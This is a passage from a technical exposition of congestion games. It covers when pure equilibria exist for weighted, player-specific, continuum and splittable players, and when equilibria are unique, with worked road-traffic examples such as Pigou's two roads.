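Harks and Klimm point out that most cost functions engineers use don't guarantee a pure equilibrium when players have weights. Road planners commonly use a fourth power of the load, and a standard model of delay on a communication link with capacity u and load x uses 1/(u − x). For each kind of function, some game with three weighted players has no pure equilibrium. With only two players, the guarantee covers many more functions. It holds for continuous costs if each is monotonic and any two non-constant ones differ only by a multiple and an added constant. Two players are therefore guaranteed a pure equilibrium if every link has delay 1/(u − x) with the same u.

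These results show that some games have no pure equilibrium, but most games may still have one. Harks and Klimm note that deciding whether a particular weighted game has one is NP-hard. Restricting the strategies can also guarantee a pure equilibrium. If each player chooses a single resource and costs never fall with load, one exists whatever the weights. The same is true if each player may choose, say, any three resources from a personal list.

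### Players with different costs

Rosenthal's model can represent a player's dislike of a route by adding a constant to that player's cost for it, but all players must react to crowding in the same way. In *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, Milchtaich (1996) dropped this requirement and gave each player their own cost function for each resource, but assumed that each player chooses only one resource and that costs never fall as the number of users rises. Each player still adds one unit to the load.

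One of Milchtaich's motivations was an experiment in which six sticklebacks received food at the two ends of a tank. On average, the fish divided between the ends in proportion to the food supply, so no fish could eat faster by moving. Milchtaich asked whether such a distribution always exists when there are more feeding places and the animals differ in their food preferences or their fear of predators.

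An equilibrium does exist in these games, although they generally have no potential and best replies can cycle. In one of Milchtaich's examples, converted here from payoffs to costs, three players choose among resources X, Y and Z. Each player has a favourite, which costs 0 alone and 6 when shared, and a second choice, which costs 2 alone and 5 when shared. The third resource is too expensive to consider.

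| Player | Favourite | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Z | Y |
| Player 2 | X | Z |
| Player 3 | Y | X |

The following moves are all best replies, and the last one leads back to the first row.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Next move | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | X | X | player 1 to Z | 2 to 0 |
| Z | X | X | player 2 to Z | 6 to 5 |
| Z | Z | X | player 3 to Y | 2 to 0 |
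| Z | Z | Y | player 1 to Y | 6 to 5 |
| Y | Z | Y | player 2 to X | 2 to 0 |
| Y | X | Y | player 3 to X | 6 to 5 |

Every player prefers the favourite when neither option is shared, but prefers the second choice when both are shared. This reversal keeps the cycle going. The game still has two pure equilibria, one in which all three players have their favourites and one in which all three have their second choices.

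Milchtaich proves that an equilibrium always exists by adding the players one at a time. Suppose the players already present are in equilibrium and a newcomer picks whichever resource is best for the newcomer. That resource now has one extra user. If one of its users would prefer to leave, that player moves to their best alternative, which then has the extra user instead, and the process repeats.

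A player who moves chooses the new resource even though it then has the extra user and every other resource is at its least crowded. That player therefore never wants to move again, so the chain ends after at most one move per player. When it ends, players who haven't moved and whose resource doesn't have the extra user have no reason to move, because their resource is no more crowded than before and the alternatives are no less crowded. Players on the resource with the extra user don't want to leave either, since otherwise the chain would have continued.

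Milchtaich also proved that from every starting point, some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium. So if the next player to move is chosen at random, the players reach an equilibrium with probability 1. In the first row of the table, for example, player 2 could have moved before player 1 and gone to Z, which would have left each of the three players alone on their second choice.

The result can't be generalized much further. Milchtaich gives a game with three resources and three players, who have weights 1, 2 and 3 and individual cost functions. Each player effectively has two options, left and right, and wants to choose the opposite of what the previous player in the circle chose. Three players can't all do this at once, so there is no pure equilibrium. If strategies can contain several resources, individual cost functions are enough to represent matching pennies even when all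 the weights are equal.

### Schmeidler's theorem

With a continuum of players, neither differences in taste nor routes with several roads threaten the guarantee. Schmeidler proved this in 1973 for players who choose from a finite set of actions. The theorem has three conditions:

- each player's payoff from each action changes continuously as the choices of the population change;
- for any two actions, the set of players who prefer one to the other has a definite size;
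- each player's payoff depends only on that player's own action and on how much of the population takes each action.

The first two conditions guarantee an equilibrium if players may randomize, and the third guarantees one in which they don't. The theorem does not require any two players to have the same payoffs, or the payoffs to come from shared resources.

To prove that an equilibrium exists, it is enough to find a division of the population that can result when every player responds optimally to it. Take any division x, such as 40 per cent on one road and 60 per cent on another, and calculate every player's costs as if x were the actual traffic. Let B(x) be the set of divisions that can result when every player chooses a lowest-cost action. B(x) may contain more than one division, because indifferent players can go either way. If x is in B(x), everybody is already choosing a lowest-cost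 action, so x is an equilibrium.

In Pigou's example, let x be the share on the narrow road. For every x below 1, the narrow road is faster, so everyone chooses it and B(x) contains only 1. At x = 1 the roads take the same time, and B(1) contains every number from 0 to 1. This includes 1 itself, so x = 1 is the equilibrium.

In general, a fixed-point theorem like the one Nash used shows that some x belongs to B(x), provided that B(x) has no gaps and doesn't jump when x changes slightly. There are no gaps because players who are indifferent between actions can divide among them in any proportion. Continuous payoffs prevent jumps, since an action can stop having the lowest cost only after tying with another, and at the tie B(x) includes both.

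This argument never adds up costs along a path, so it works whether or not a potential exists. Suppose there are three roads, and the cost of each is the amount of traffic on the next one, with the first following the third. More traffic on the second road raises the cost of the first, but more traffic on the first doesn't affect the cost of the second. These costs have no potential, but if a third of the traffic takes each road, all three cost 1/3 and nobody can gain by switching.

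### Unequal players in a continuum

Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026), in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, study a population whose members contribute unequally to congestion. In one application, drivers of electric vehicles who need different amounts of energy each choose one charging station. Each driver has a personal cost for the station, such as the distance to it, plus a congestion cost that depends on who else goes there.

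A congestion game in which players add different amounts to the load generally has no exact potential. Suppose a van adds twice as much to the load as a car, but every vehicle at the same station has the same delay. An extra van then increases each car's delay by twice as much as an extra car increases each van's delay. An exact potential requires these two effects to be equal.

Multiplying each player's cost by the player's size solves this problem. If we double every cost for the vans, each van still prefers the same station, but the effect of cars on vans doubles and now matches the effect of vans on cars. More generally, let Φ be the usual sum of integrals, with the load on each resource equal to the total size of its users. If a small number ε of players of size s move from S to T, the load they move is ε × s, so

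change in Φ ≈ ε × s × (C_T − C_S).

When a player of size s switches strategy, Φ changes by s times the change in that player's cost, so Φ is a weighted potential. Φ can also include players' personal costs, each multiplied by the player's size. Dupont and colleagues likewise find that a weighted potential always exists when congestion depends on a single measure of size and every player's size is positive. Planners use such a measure when they count a lorry as two cars.

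The same multiplication wasn't enough for finitely many weighted players, because the sum still depended on the order of arrival. In a continuum, that dependence disappears. With a smooth cost function and n players whose weights are all about 1/n, swapping two neighbours in the order changes the sum by at most about 1/n³. Fewer than n² swaps can turn any order into any other, so the total change is at most about 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

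Rescaling can fail when congestion depends on two different measures. Suppose drivers can charge at home for a fixed cost or go to one of two stations. The cost of the first station rises with the number of vehicles there, because of the queue. The cost of the second rises with the total energy drawn there, and a van draws three times as much as a car. At the first station, vans and cars affect each other equally, so they would need equal weights. At the second, an extra van affects a car three times as much as an extra car affects a van, so a van would need three times the weight of a car, and no choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

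A pure equilibrium exists even then. Dupont and colleagues prove this by adding a small random amount to each player's cost for each resource. The share of each kind of player choosing a resource then varies smoothly with the congestion, so by a fixed-point theorem there is a division of players among resources that they would choose again given the congestion it creates. The proof then lets the random amounts shrink to zero. It assumes that, for any fixed difference in congestion between two resources, almost no player is indifferent between them. In the limit, almost every player therefore has a single lowest-cost resource and chooses it with certainty.

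### A road with a jump in its cost

These results for a continuum all assume continuous costs. Without continuity, an equilibrium may not exist, as in the following example with two roads. The first road costs each user 0 when its load is at most 1/2, and 1 when its load is higher. The second always costs 1/2. Total traffic is 1, and x is the share on the first road.

If x is at most 1/2, the first road has cost 0, and at least half of the travellers are on the other road, which has cost 1/2. Any one of them could reduce their cost to 0 by switching, since one traveller doesn't change the load. If x is more than 1/2, everyone on the first road has cost 1 and could reduce it to 1/2 by switching. So no value of x is a Wardrop equilibrium. In the notation of Schmeidler's proof, B(x) jumps from 1 to 0 just after x = 1/2, without passing through the values in between.

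With finitely many equal drivers, these roads always have an equilibrium. If there are ten drivers, each adding 1/10 to the load, five take each road in equilibrium. The five on the first road have a cost of 0. If a sixth joined them, the load would rise to 0.6, and the newcomer's cost would be 1 instead of 1/2. An even split is an equilibrium for every even number of drivers. For an odd number, the first road takes one driver fewer than the second. With a million drivers, a driver on the second road stays there only because switching would add one-millionth to the first road's load, whereas in the continuum model a single driver adds nothing to the load.

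The integral potential Φ still has a minimum in this example, at x = 1/2, but it isn't an equilibrium. For x up to 1/2, Φ = (1 − x)/2, which falls as x rises. Above 1/2, the first road contributes x − 1/2, so Φ = x/2, which rises. The proof that a minimum is an equilibrium relies on a road's cost staying about the same when a little traffic is added, and here the first road's cost jumps from 0 to 1.

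An equilibrium does exist if the cost function rises steeply but continuously. For example, if the cost of the first road rises linearly from 0 at a load of 0.5 to 1 at a load of 0.501, there is an equilibrium at a load of 0.5005, where both roads have cost 1/2.

### Roads with a fixed capacity

A strict limit on a resource's load acts like a jump to a prohibitive cost. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) considers a continuum of travellers who value destinations differently and use resources that may have such limits. Schmeidler's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when there are no limits, but an equilibrium may not exist when some resources have them.

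One example is Pigou's pair of roads with a capacity of 1/2 on the narrow road. While the load there is below 1/2, travellers on the wide road have a cost of 1 and can lower it by switching. At exactly 1/2, the narrow road has a cost of 1/2, and a single traveller can still switch to it without exceeding the capacity, because one traveller adds nothing to the load. Above 1/2, the load exceeds the capacity and everybody on the narrow road wants to leave.

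One way to restore an equilibrium is to let only groups of positive size deviate. Any group that moved to the full road would exceed its capacity, so half the traffic on each road is now an equilibrium. Another approach, common in traffic planning, defines an equilibrium as a division that minimizes the integral potential among those that respect the capacities. Such a minimum exists whenever the traffic can fit on the network. Su and colleagues show that, when travellers have no choice of destination, every equilibrium under the original definition is such a minimum, but some of these minima do not meet that definition.

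An equilibrium can also exist under the original definition if there is a charge or a queue. If either one adds 1/2 to the cost for everyone on the narrow road, the total cost of that road at a load of 1/2 is 1, the same as the other road, so nobody wants to switch. This is probably closer to what happens on a real road that is full, where drivers who try to enter have to wait.

### Infinitely many actions

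Schmeidler's theorem also assumes that players choose from finitely many actions. This is reasonable for routes through a network, but less so for departure times, which can be any moment of the morning. In *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum*, Khan, Rath and Sun (1994) gave counterexamples showing that the theorem's restrictions on the number of actions can't be relaxed. This had been an open question since 1973.

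For an example of this kind of failure, let the travellers be the points t between 0 and 1, and suppose traveller t wants to leave exactly t hours before or after noon. Each slightly prefers whichever side of noon is less popular among travellers with smaller t, and this preference varies continuously with everybody's departure times. If one side were more popular over some stretch of the line, all the travellers there would choose the other side, which is a contradiction. So in equilibrium, exactly half of the travellers in every stretch, however short, must leave before noon.

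No set with a definite length has this property, because if we zoom in far enough on almost any point of the line, the set fills either nearly all of the surrounding stretch or nearly none of it. The travellers therefore can't produce the required pattern if each makes a single fixed choice, although they could if each tossed a coin. The problem doesn't arise with finitely many actions, because the choices only have to produce a finite list of totals, and we can always cut a line into pieces of the right lengths.

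In *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, Khan, Rath and colleagues attribute such failures to representing the players by an ordinary line. They show that pure equilibria exist in general if and only if the line is replaced by a richer continuum, called a saturated probability space. Such a space contains sets that include exactly half of the travellers at every point of the original line.

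## What counts as an equilibrium: whole, random and divided choices

In the non-atomic model, the traffic between two places can divide among routes in any proportion, and no traveller changes the load on any route by switching. Neither is true in Rosenthal's model. Both differences affect what counts as an equilibrium, and their effects are easy to confuse because the differences appear together. The example of a large haulage firm helps to separate them, because the firm can divide its lorries among routes but still affects the traffic on each.

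### The cost of joining

A traveller has no reason to move if no alternative would be cheaper, but the two models calculate the cost of the alternative differently. Suppose each strategy is a single road and total traffic is 1. Each of n whole players then adds 1/n to the load, so a player on road S has no reason to move to road T if

c_S(x_S) ≤ c_T(x_T + 1/n).

For a negligible traveller, the 1/n disappears, leaving a comparison of two costs at current loads, which anyone could get from a traffic report.

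If costs rise with load, the extra 1/n makes switching less attractive, so whole players making the same trip can have different costs in equilibrium. In Pigou's two-road example, the narrow road's cost is its share of the traffic, and the wide road's cost is always 1. Suppose k of the n players take the narrow road. Each has a cost of k/n, which is never more than 1, so none of them gains by switching. A player on the wide road would have a cost of (k + 1)/n after switching, which is less than 1 unless k = n − 1. So in a pure equilibrium, either all the players or all but one take the narrow road.

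With two players, one on each road is an equilibrium, with costs of 1/2 and 1. The player on the wide road, whose cost is 1, would still have a cost of 1 after switching. In a continuum, these costs could not occur in equilibrium, because any traveller on the wide road could switch and have a cost of 1/2.

The costs of the two roads differ by only 1/n here, so the difference shrinks as players become smaller. On the road whose cost jumps from 0 to 1 when it carries more than half the traffic, the difference stays at 1/2 for any even number of drivers. If costs fall with load, as with Sandholm's two options that people want to share, the extra player makes moving more attractive instead.

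### A lottery is not a divided flow

Consider again two travellers on two identical roads, where each road's cost equals its load. If the traffic splits evenly, each traveller has a cost of 1. If each traveller tosses a fair coin instead, the expected load on each road is still 1. But half the time both travellers choose the same road and each has a cost of 2, so the expected cost is 1.5.

These lotteries are a mixed equilibrium. Whichever road a traveller takes, the other traveller is there with probability 1/2, so the expected cost is 1 + 1/2. The average load on a road is 1, but the average load a traveller encounters is 1.5, because the road a traveller takes is never empty.

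The extra cost arises because the travellers toss separate coins. If they shared one coin, with one going left on heads and the other on tails, each would still take each road half the time, but at a cost of 1. A mixed equilibrium doesn't allow this, because its lotteries are independent.

The extra cost shrinks as travellers become smaller. Suppose n travellers share the same total traffic of 2, so each adds 2/n to the load, and all of them toss coins. Each of the n − 1 others adds 1/n on average to whichever road a traveller takes, so the expected cost there is

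2/n + (n − 1)/n = 1 + 1/n.

This is 1.5 for two travellers, 1.1 for ten and 1.001 for a thousand.

Rosenthal pointed out that randomized choices do not correspond to fractional solutions of the continuous model. Another of his examples shows this with only one traveller, and so without any interaction. Two roads lead to the destination, and the cost of each is the square root of its load. Sending the traveller's whole unit of load down either road costs √1 = 1. Choosing the road by coin toss also costs 1, since the whole unit still ends up on one road.

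In the continuous model, half a unit of flow takes each road and arrives after √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 time units, so all of the flow seems to arrive in less than one time unit. A single indivisible traveller can't make the trip that fast, because the saving depends on the travel time at a load of 1/2, which one traveller never produces. A firm with a hundred vans, however, could send fifty along each road, and its saving would be real.

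Rosenthal suggested interpreting the continuous solution as minimizing either the longest travel time of any part of the flow or the average travel time, weighted by flow. Both interpretations are correct in this example. On Pigou's roads, however, the equilibrium does not minimize the average, although Rosenthal wrote that both interpretations are valid in general.

The notation causes some of the confusion, since the pair (1/2, 1/2) can stand for probabilities or for shares. Milchtaich (2000), in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, replaces each player in a finite game with m copies, each with 1/m of the original weight, and records the share of the copies that chooses each action. Milchtaich calls this list of shares a mixed strategy, but stresses that it is not a lottery.

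### Why a continuum can do without lotteries

In matching pennies, the players need lotteries to reach an equilibrium. In a continuum, fixed shares can often do the same job. Suppose 60 per cent of travellers come from one town and take a bridge with probability 2/3 and a tunnel with probability 1/3. The rest come from another town and take the bridge with probability 1/4. The bridge then has a load of

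0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5.

Now suppose that exactly two thirds of the first town's travellers and a quarter of the second town's always take the bridge, while everyone else always takes the tunnel. The loads, and therefore the costs, are the same as before. If the lotteries were an equilibrium, travellers randomized only between their lowest-cost routes, so each is still on a lowest-cost route. The result is a pure equilibrium with the same traffic, and game theorists call this replacement purification.

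Purification relies on the fact that, in a continuum, a group can divide in exactly the required proportions and a traveller who settles on one route does not change the load there. Carmona's *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Large Games* (2004) gives an example in which the players' tiny influence rules out a pure equilibrium. Half of the players want the option that fewer of the others choose, and half want the option that more of the others choose. In a continuum, it is an equilibrium for half of each group to choose each option, since both options are then equally popular.

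With 1,000 players, the even split is not an equilibrium. A crowd-follower on the left has 499 others on the left and 500 on the right, so wants to move right. An unequal split isn't an equilibrium either, because all 500 crowd-avoiders would want the less popular option, which would then have at least 500 players and no longer be less popular. So there is no pure equilibrium, although with Carmona's payoffs a crowd-follower gains only about 0.001 by leaving the even split. Rosenthal's theorem doesn't apply because the players react to crowding in different ways.

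Schmeidler's theorem for finitely many actions guarantees a pure equilibrium when each player's payoff depends only on their own action and on the share of players choosing each action. *Lipschitz games* (2011) distinguishes this restriction from the assumption that a change by one opponent leaves a player's payoff the same, which does not by itself guarantee a pure equilibrium.

We can see why by changing the example with departure times before and after noon. Suppose the travellers choose between just two roads, and each prefers the road that is less popular among the travellers to their left. No single traveller affects anybody else, but it matters who takes each road, not just how many do. There is again no pure equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which everybody chooses by tossing a coin.

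### Almost every traveller

In an atomic equilibrium, no player can gain by moving. A non-atomic equilibrium requires this only of almost every player, meaning that the exceptions together have size zero. If one traveller in a continuum takes a route that takes twice as long as another, the loads stay the same, so nobody else has a reason to react. The same is true if the travellers at the points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on all choose badly, because these points, though infinitely many, have a total length of zero.

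Wardrop's condition already includes this exception, because it applies only to strategies with a positive amount of traffic. A finite game has no such exception. With a million drivers, the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium if even one of them is on a needlessly slow road.

If individual travellers matter so little, a model can leave them out altogether. In 1984 the economist Andreu Mas-Colell reformulated Schmeidler's theory in terms of distributions. A type is now a payoff function, and the model specifies how much of the population has each type. An equilibrium distribution specifies how much of the population has each combination of type and action. It must satisfy two conditions:

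- the amounts for each type add up to that type's share of the population;
- the whole population, except possibly a part of size zero, has combinations in which the action is a best choice for the type, given how many people choose each action.

Suppose a coast road and an inland road each cost their share of the traffic. For 30 per cent of travellers, who like the sea, the inland road costs an extra 0.5. The following is an equilibrium distribution:

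| | Coast road | Inland road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likes the sea** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **No preference** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Load** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both roads cost 0.5 for people with no preference, so they can take either. The inland road would cost the others 1. The table doesn't specify which of the people with no preference take the coast road, and nobody's cost depends on it.

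With finitely many actions, as Carmona notes, one can turn an equilibrium distribution into a choice for each player, but this can fail with infinitely many. The example with departure times has an equilibrium distribution, in which half the travellers of every type leave before noon, but it has no pure equilibrium when the players are points on an ordinary line.

### Tossing a continuum of coins

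Purification replaces lotteries with fixed choices. Keeping the lotteries would not by itself guarantee results in the right proportions, because the ordinary law of large numbers doesn't extend directly to a continuum of travellers. The law states that the share of heads approaches 1/2 as the number of independent tosses of a fair coin grows. In a million tosses, the number of heads is typically within about 500 of half a million. But if each traveller in a continuum tosses a coin, the set of travellers who get heads may have no well-defined length.

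Suppose the tosses were regular enough to allow averages over travellers and over outcomes in either order. Mathematicians call this joint measurability. Then:

1. In any stretch of the line, the variance of the amount of heads is an average over all pairs of travellers in that stretch.
2. Pairs of different travellers contribute nothing to the variance, because their tosses are independent.
3. Pairs that match a traveller with themselves form the diagonal of a square, which has no area, so they contribute nothing either.
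4. The variance is therefore zero, and exactly half of the stretch gets heads with probability 1.

This would have to hold for all stretches at once, since it is enough to check those whose endpoints are fractions. But no set with a definite length contains exactly half of every stretch, so the tosses can't be regular in this sense. Khan, Rath and colleagues (2015) cite a more general result in *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games*. Independent choices by a continuum of players are jointly measurable, in the usual sense, only if almost every player's choice is non-random.

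Schmeidler's model avoids this problem because nobody tosses a coin. Each player has a list of probabilities, and the load on a road is the players' average probability of taking it. This is enough to define an equilibrium, but it leaves open whether independent lotteries would produce the same loads.

Answering that question requires a different continuum. Loeb spaces come from nonstandard analysis, a rigorous treatment of infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. One can build a Loeb space from N players, where N is an infinitely large whole number, by giving each player a weight of 1/N and rounding away infinitely small differences. Calculations for finite populations carry over to these N players, so the share of heads almost certainly differs from 1/2 by only an infinitely small amount, which the rounding removes.

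*Why Saturated Probability Spaces Are Necessary* (Keisler and Sun, 2009) explains that atomless Loeb spaces are saturated and have many more measurable sets than the ordinary line. On a saturated space of players, one can enlarge the collection of measurable events so that players' lotteries can be independent and averages over players and over random outcomes can be taken in either order. An exact law of large numbers then holds, so with probability 1 the share of players who take each action equals the average probability of taking it.

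Khan and colleagues use this law to prove that the two ways of describing random choices in a continuum are equivalent. Every equilibrium in independent lotteries gives an equilibrium in Schmeidler's lists of probabilities, and every equilibrium in such lists comes from independent lotteries. They also prove that independent lotteries are an equilibrium if and only if, with probability 1, the resulting choices form a pure equilibrium.

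In a continuum, the loads after the lotteries have run are exactly what everybody expected. A traveller who was indifferent before the toss is therefore still indifferent afterwards, and almost nobody regrets their choice. In the example with two travellers and two roads, however, each traveller wishes they had chosen differently whenever their coins send them to the same road.

### Players who divide their traffic

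A splittable player controls a definite amount of traffic and can divide it among several options. Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, studied users who send data over shared links and contrasted them with users in transport models, who each control only an infinitesimal part of the flow, such as one car. Haurie and Marcotte had studied a similar game on roads in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983), where each player corresponds to an origin and a destination.

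Suppose a player has an amount y of traffic on a road with total load x, so the player's cost there is y × c(x). Sending a little more traffic, ε, along this road has two effects. The extra traffic itself costs about ε × c(x). It also slows the traffic that the player already has there, which costs about y × ε × c′(x), where c′ is the slope of the cost function. The cost per extra unit is therefore

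c(x) + y × c′(x).

In equilibrium, this marginal cost is the same on every road a player uses and at least as high on every road the player doesn't use. *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) applies the model to freight companies, where costs combine prices with delays, and explains the second term as the company's ability to affect prices. The table compares the conditions under which three kinds of player would not want to move traffic from road S to road T.

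| Player | Condition |
|---|---|
| **Whole player of size w** | c_S(x_S) ≤ c_T(x_T + w) |
| **Splittable player with y_S on S and y_T on T** | c_S(x_S) + y_S × c_S′(x_S) ≤ c_T(x_T) + y_T × c_T′(x_T) |
| **Negligible traveller** | c_S(x_S) ≤ c_T(x_T) |

Influence affects whole and splittable players differently. A whole player considers only the crowding they would cause on the new road, because none of their traffic stays behind to benefit from the space they leave. A splittable player who keeps some traffic on the old road does benefit from that space. When costs rise with load, influence therefore discourages a whole player from moving, but it can encourage a splittable player to move some traffic off a crowded road.

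On the two identical roads, one whole traveller on each road is an equilibrium. If the travellers could divide their units, it would not be. With one traveller entirely on the right-hand road, the other could send three quarters of a unit left and a quarter right, at a cost of

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.875,

which is less than the cost of 1 for going left with the whole unit. The only equilibrium for two splittable players has both dividing their traffic equally. Each then has a cost of 1, not the 1.5 that results from tossing coins.

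Splittable players don't need lotteries for an equilibrium to exist if each player's total cost is continuous and is a convex function of that player's own flow. Given what the others do, the average of two best divisions is then also a best division, so Orda and colleagues can use a fixed-point theorem, as Nash did for lotteries. Rosenthal's taxi dispatcher also controls more than one unit of traffic, but can't average two plans when the average would send half a taxi through B.

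### Pigou's roads with n players

Suppose n splittable players each control 1/n of the traffic on Pigou's two roads. The narrow road's cost is its load x, which has slope 1, so a player with y on that road has a marginal cost of x + y there. The wide road always costs 1. A player who uses both roads must therefore have

x + y = 1.

This gives every player the same y, so x = ny. Substituting gives y = 1/(n + 1), and the share of traffic on the narrow road is

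x = n/(n + 1).

Each player has 1/n of the traffic and sends 1/(n + 1) of the total along the narrow road, so every player uses both roads. The average cost of the traffic is x² + (1 − x), which equals (n² + n + 1)/(n + 1)². For whole players, the average cost is 1 if all take the narrow road and (n² − n + 1)/n² if one stays on the wide road.

| Number of players | Splittable players: share on narrow road | Splittable players: average cost | Whole players, all on narrow road: average cost | Whole players, one on wide road: average cost |
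|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.990 |

A single whole player has a delay of 1 on either road. A single splittable player can divide their traffic equally between the roads and reduce the average delay to 0.75, the lowest possible. This player keeps half of the traffic off the narrow road because they bear all of the delay it causes.

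Two splittable players each bear only part of the delay their traffic causes. Each sends a third of the total traffic along the narrow road and a sixth along the wide one, and the average cost rises to 7/9. Two whole players do slightly better if they take different roads, with an average of 0.75, but this would not be an equilibrium if they could divide their traffic. The player on the wide road has half the total traffic and a cost of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Moving half of this traffic to the narrow road would reduce the player's cost to 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4375.

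As the number of splittable players grows, each bears a smaller share of the delay that their own traffic causes, and the share of traffic on the narrow road approaches 1. Players can divide their traffic no matter how many of them there are, so this ability doesn't explain why the narrow road fills in the continuum. It fills because individual players lose their influence on the delay.

Whole players also have mixed equilibria on these roads, but only one player randomizes in each. The narrow road costs a player less than 1 in expectation unless all the others are certain to take it. So n − 1 players must take it for certain, and the remaining player can choose between the roads with any probabilities, since both cost that player 1. Even with many players, these equilibria differ from the splittable equilibrium, in which every player uses both roads.

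Cominetti and colleagues also found a potential for equal splittable players who all make the same trip. It is the social cost plus n − 1 times the integral potential of the non-atomic game. On Pigou's roads, this is

x² + (1 − x) + (n − 1) × [x²/2 + (1 − x)] = (n + 1)x²/2 − nx + n,

which is lowest at x = n/(n + 1), as expected. With one player, only the social cost remains. With many players, the integral potential dominates.

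A network can also have large and negligible players at once. Cominetti and colleagues credit Harker with analysing such mixed cases in 1988, and Shimkin (2007), in *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing*, considers them too. Suppose one company controls half the traffic on Pigou's roads and the other half consists of individual drivers. The individuals all take the narrow road as long as it costs less than 1. If the company has y on that road, the load there is 1/2 + y, and the company's condition is

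(1/2 + y) + y = 1,

so y = 1/4. The narrow road carries three quarters of the traffic at a cost of 0.75, and the company sends the other half of its vehicles along the wide road at a cost of 1. Its vehicles have an average cost of 0.875, while every individual driver pays 0.75. The company gains by keeping some of its vehicles off the narrow road, but the individual drivers gain more.

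## How many equilibria there are and what they cost

With ten drivers and a constant cost of 10 on the wide road, Pigou's two roads have eleven pure equilibria. Either all ten drivers take the narrow road, at a social cost of 10 × 10 = 100, or any one of them takes the wide road, which lowers the social cost to 9 × 9 + 10 = 91. In a continuum, the only equilibrium has everyone on the narrow road. The cost of selfish driving therefore depends on which equilibrium occurs in the atomic model, but usually not in the non-atomic one.

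### Several equilibria with whole players

The pure equilibria of an atomic game are the local minima of Φ on the finite set of strategy combinations, and there can be many of them. Getting from one equilibrium to a better one may require several players to switch strategies, even though the first to switch is worse off for doing so, as in Rosenthal's six-road example.

The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players. Ten separate copies of Rosenthal's network, each with its own two players, form a single game with 20 players. Each pair has two pure equilibria, one with total cost 2 and one with total cost 3, so the whole game has 2^10 = 1,024 pure equilibria, with social costs ranging from 20 to 30.

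### One set of costs in a continuum

If a continuum of travellers all have the same cost functions, and these are continuous and never fall as load rises, then each resource's cost is the same in every equilibrium. The proof uses the convexity of Φ.

Let x and y be the loads in two equilibria. Every equilibrium minimizes Φ, so Φ has the same value, m, at both. Now take the division halfway between them, in which each strategy carries the average of its traffic in the two equilibria. The load on resource k is then (x_k + y_k)/2. Because the resource's contribution to Φ is convex, its value at this load is at most the average of its values at x_k and y_k. Adding up the resources gives

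Φ(halfway) ≤ m.

Φ can't be lower than m, so the two sides are equal, and the contribution of each resource must equal the average. A convex graph that touches the midpoint of a chord is straight along the whole chord. The slope of the contribution at any load is the resource's cost there, so the cost is constant between x_k and y_k. In particular, c_k(x_k) = c_k(y_k).

The cost is therefore the same in both equilibria for every strategy, every type of traveller and the population as a whole. Roughgarden and Tardos give a version of this proof in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) and credit the result to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten.

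The argument fails when players cannot be split, because there may be no possible division halfway between two combinations of strategies. In Rosenthal's example, the halfway division would send half of each player along each route.

Loads can still differ between equilibria where costs are flat. If two roads both cost 1 at every load, any division of traffic between them is an equilibrium. When costs always rise with load, the loads on resources are unique, but the traffic on whole routes may not be. Suppose a trip has two stages, each with two identical roads, left and right. Each road carries half the traffic in equilibrium, but travellers may all keep to the side they started on, all switch sides after the first stage, or do any mixture of the two that keeps the loads equal.

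### Travellers who react differently to crowding

The proof also requires all travellers to have the same cost functions. In *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, Milchtaich (2005) gives examples where cost functions differ between travellers and a continuum of them has several equilibria with different costs.

In one of these, everyone travels between the same two towns, either on a direct road or through a village. Roads 1 and 2 lead to the village, and roads 3 and 4 lead on from it. The table shows the costs for three types of traveller, where x is the load on the road. Loads and costs are seven times Milchtaich's, to avoid fractions. If a road is not listed for a type, its cost is too high for that type to use it.

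| Type | Amount of traffic | Direct road | Route through the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 6x | road 2 (3x + 6), then road 3 (3x) |
| **B** | 2 | 6x | road 2 (8x), then road 4 (x) |
| **C** | 2 | 6x | road 1 (x), then road 3 (8x) |

Suppose type A takes the direct road and the others go through the village. The direct road has a load of 3 and a cost of 18. Each of the other roads has a load of 2, so the cost to types B and C is 16 + 2 = 18. Nobody can gain by switching, since A's route through the village would have a cost of 12 + 6 = 18.

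If the types change places, the cost is 15 + 9 = 24 for type A through the village and 6 × 4 = 24 for types B and C on the direct road. Nobody can gain by switching here either, because the cost to B or C on the village route would be 8 × 3 = 24. So this is also an equilibrium, although everybody's cost is a third higher than in the other one. Every mixture of the two is an equilibrium as well, with a cost between 18 and 24.

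On road 2, an extra unit of type A traffic raises each B traveller's cost by 8, while an extra unit of type B traffic raises each A traveller's cost by only 3. On the direct road, the two effects are equal. These costs have no potential, not even a weighted one, so the convexity argument doesn't apply.

Milchtaich shows that equilibrium loads and costs remain unique when travellers differ, provided their cost functions rise strictly with load and differ only by constants. For example, one traveller may like the coast road and another dislike it, as long as an extra thousand cars bother them equally. The usual Φ is still convex when these personal constants are added.

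When travellers react differently to crowding, the shape of the network matters. Milchtaich calls some networks with one origin and one destination nearly parallel. Such a network has either a single route or two separate routes, and in the second case it may also have any number of extra paths that all join the same two points. These points may be the origin and destination, two places on the same route, or one place on each route.

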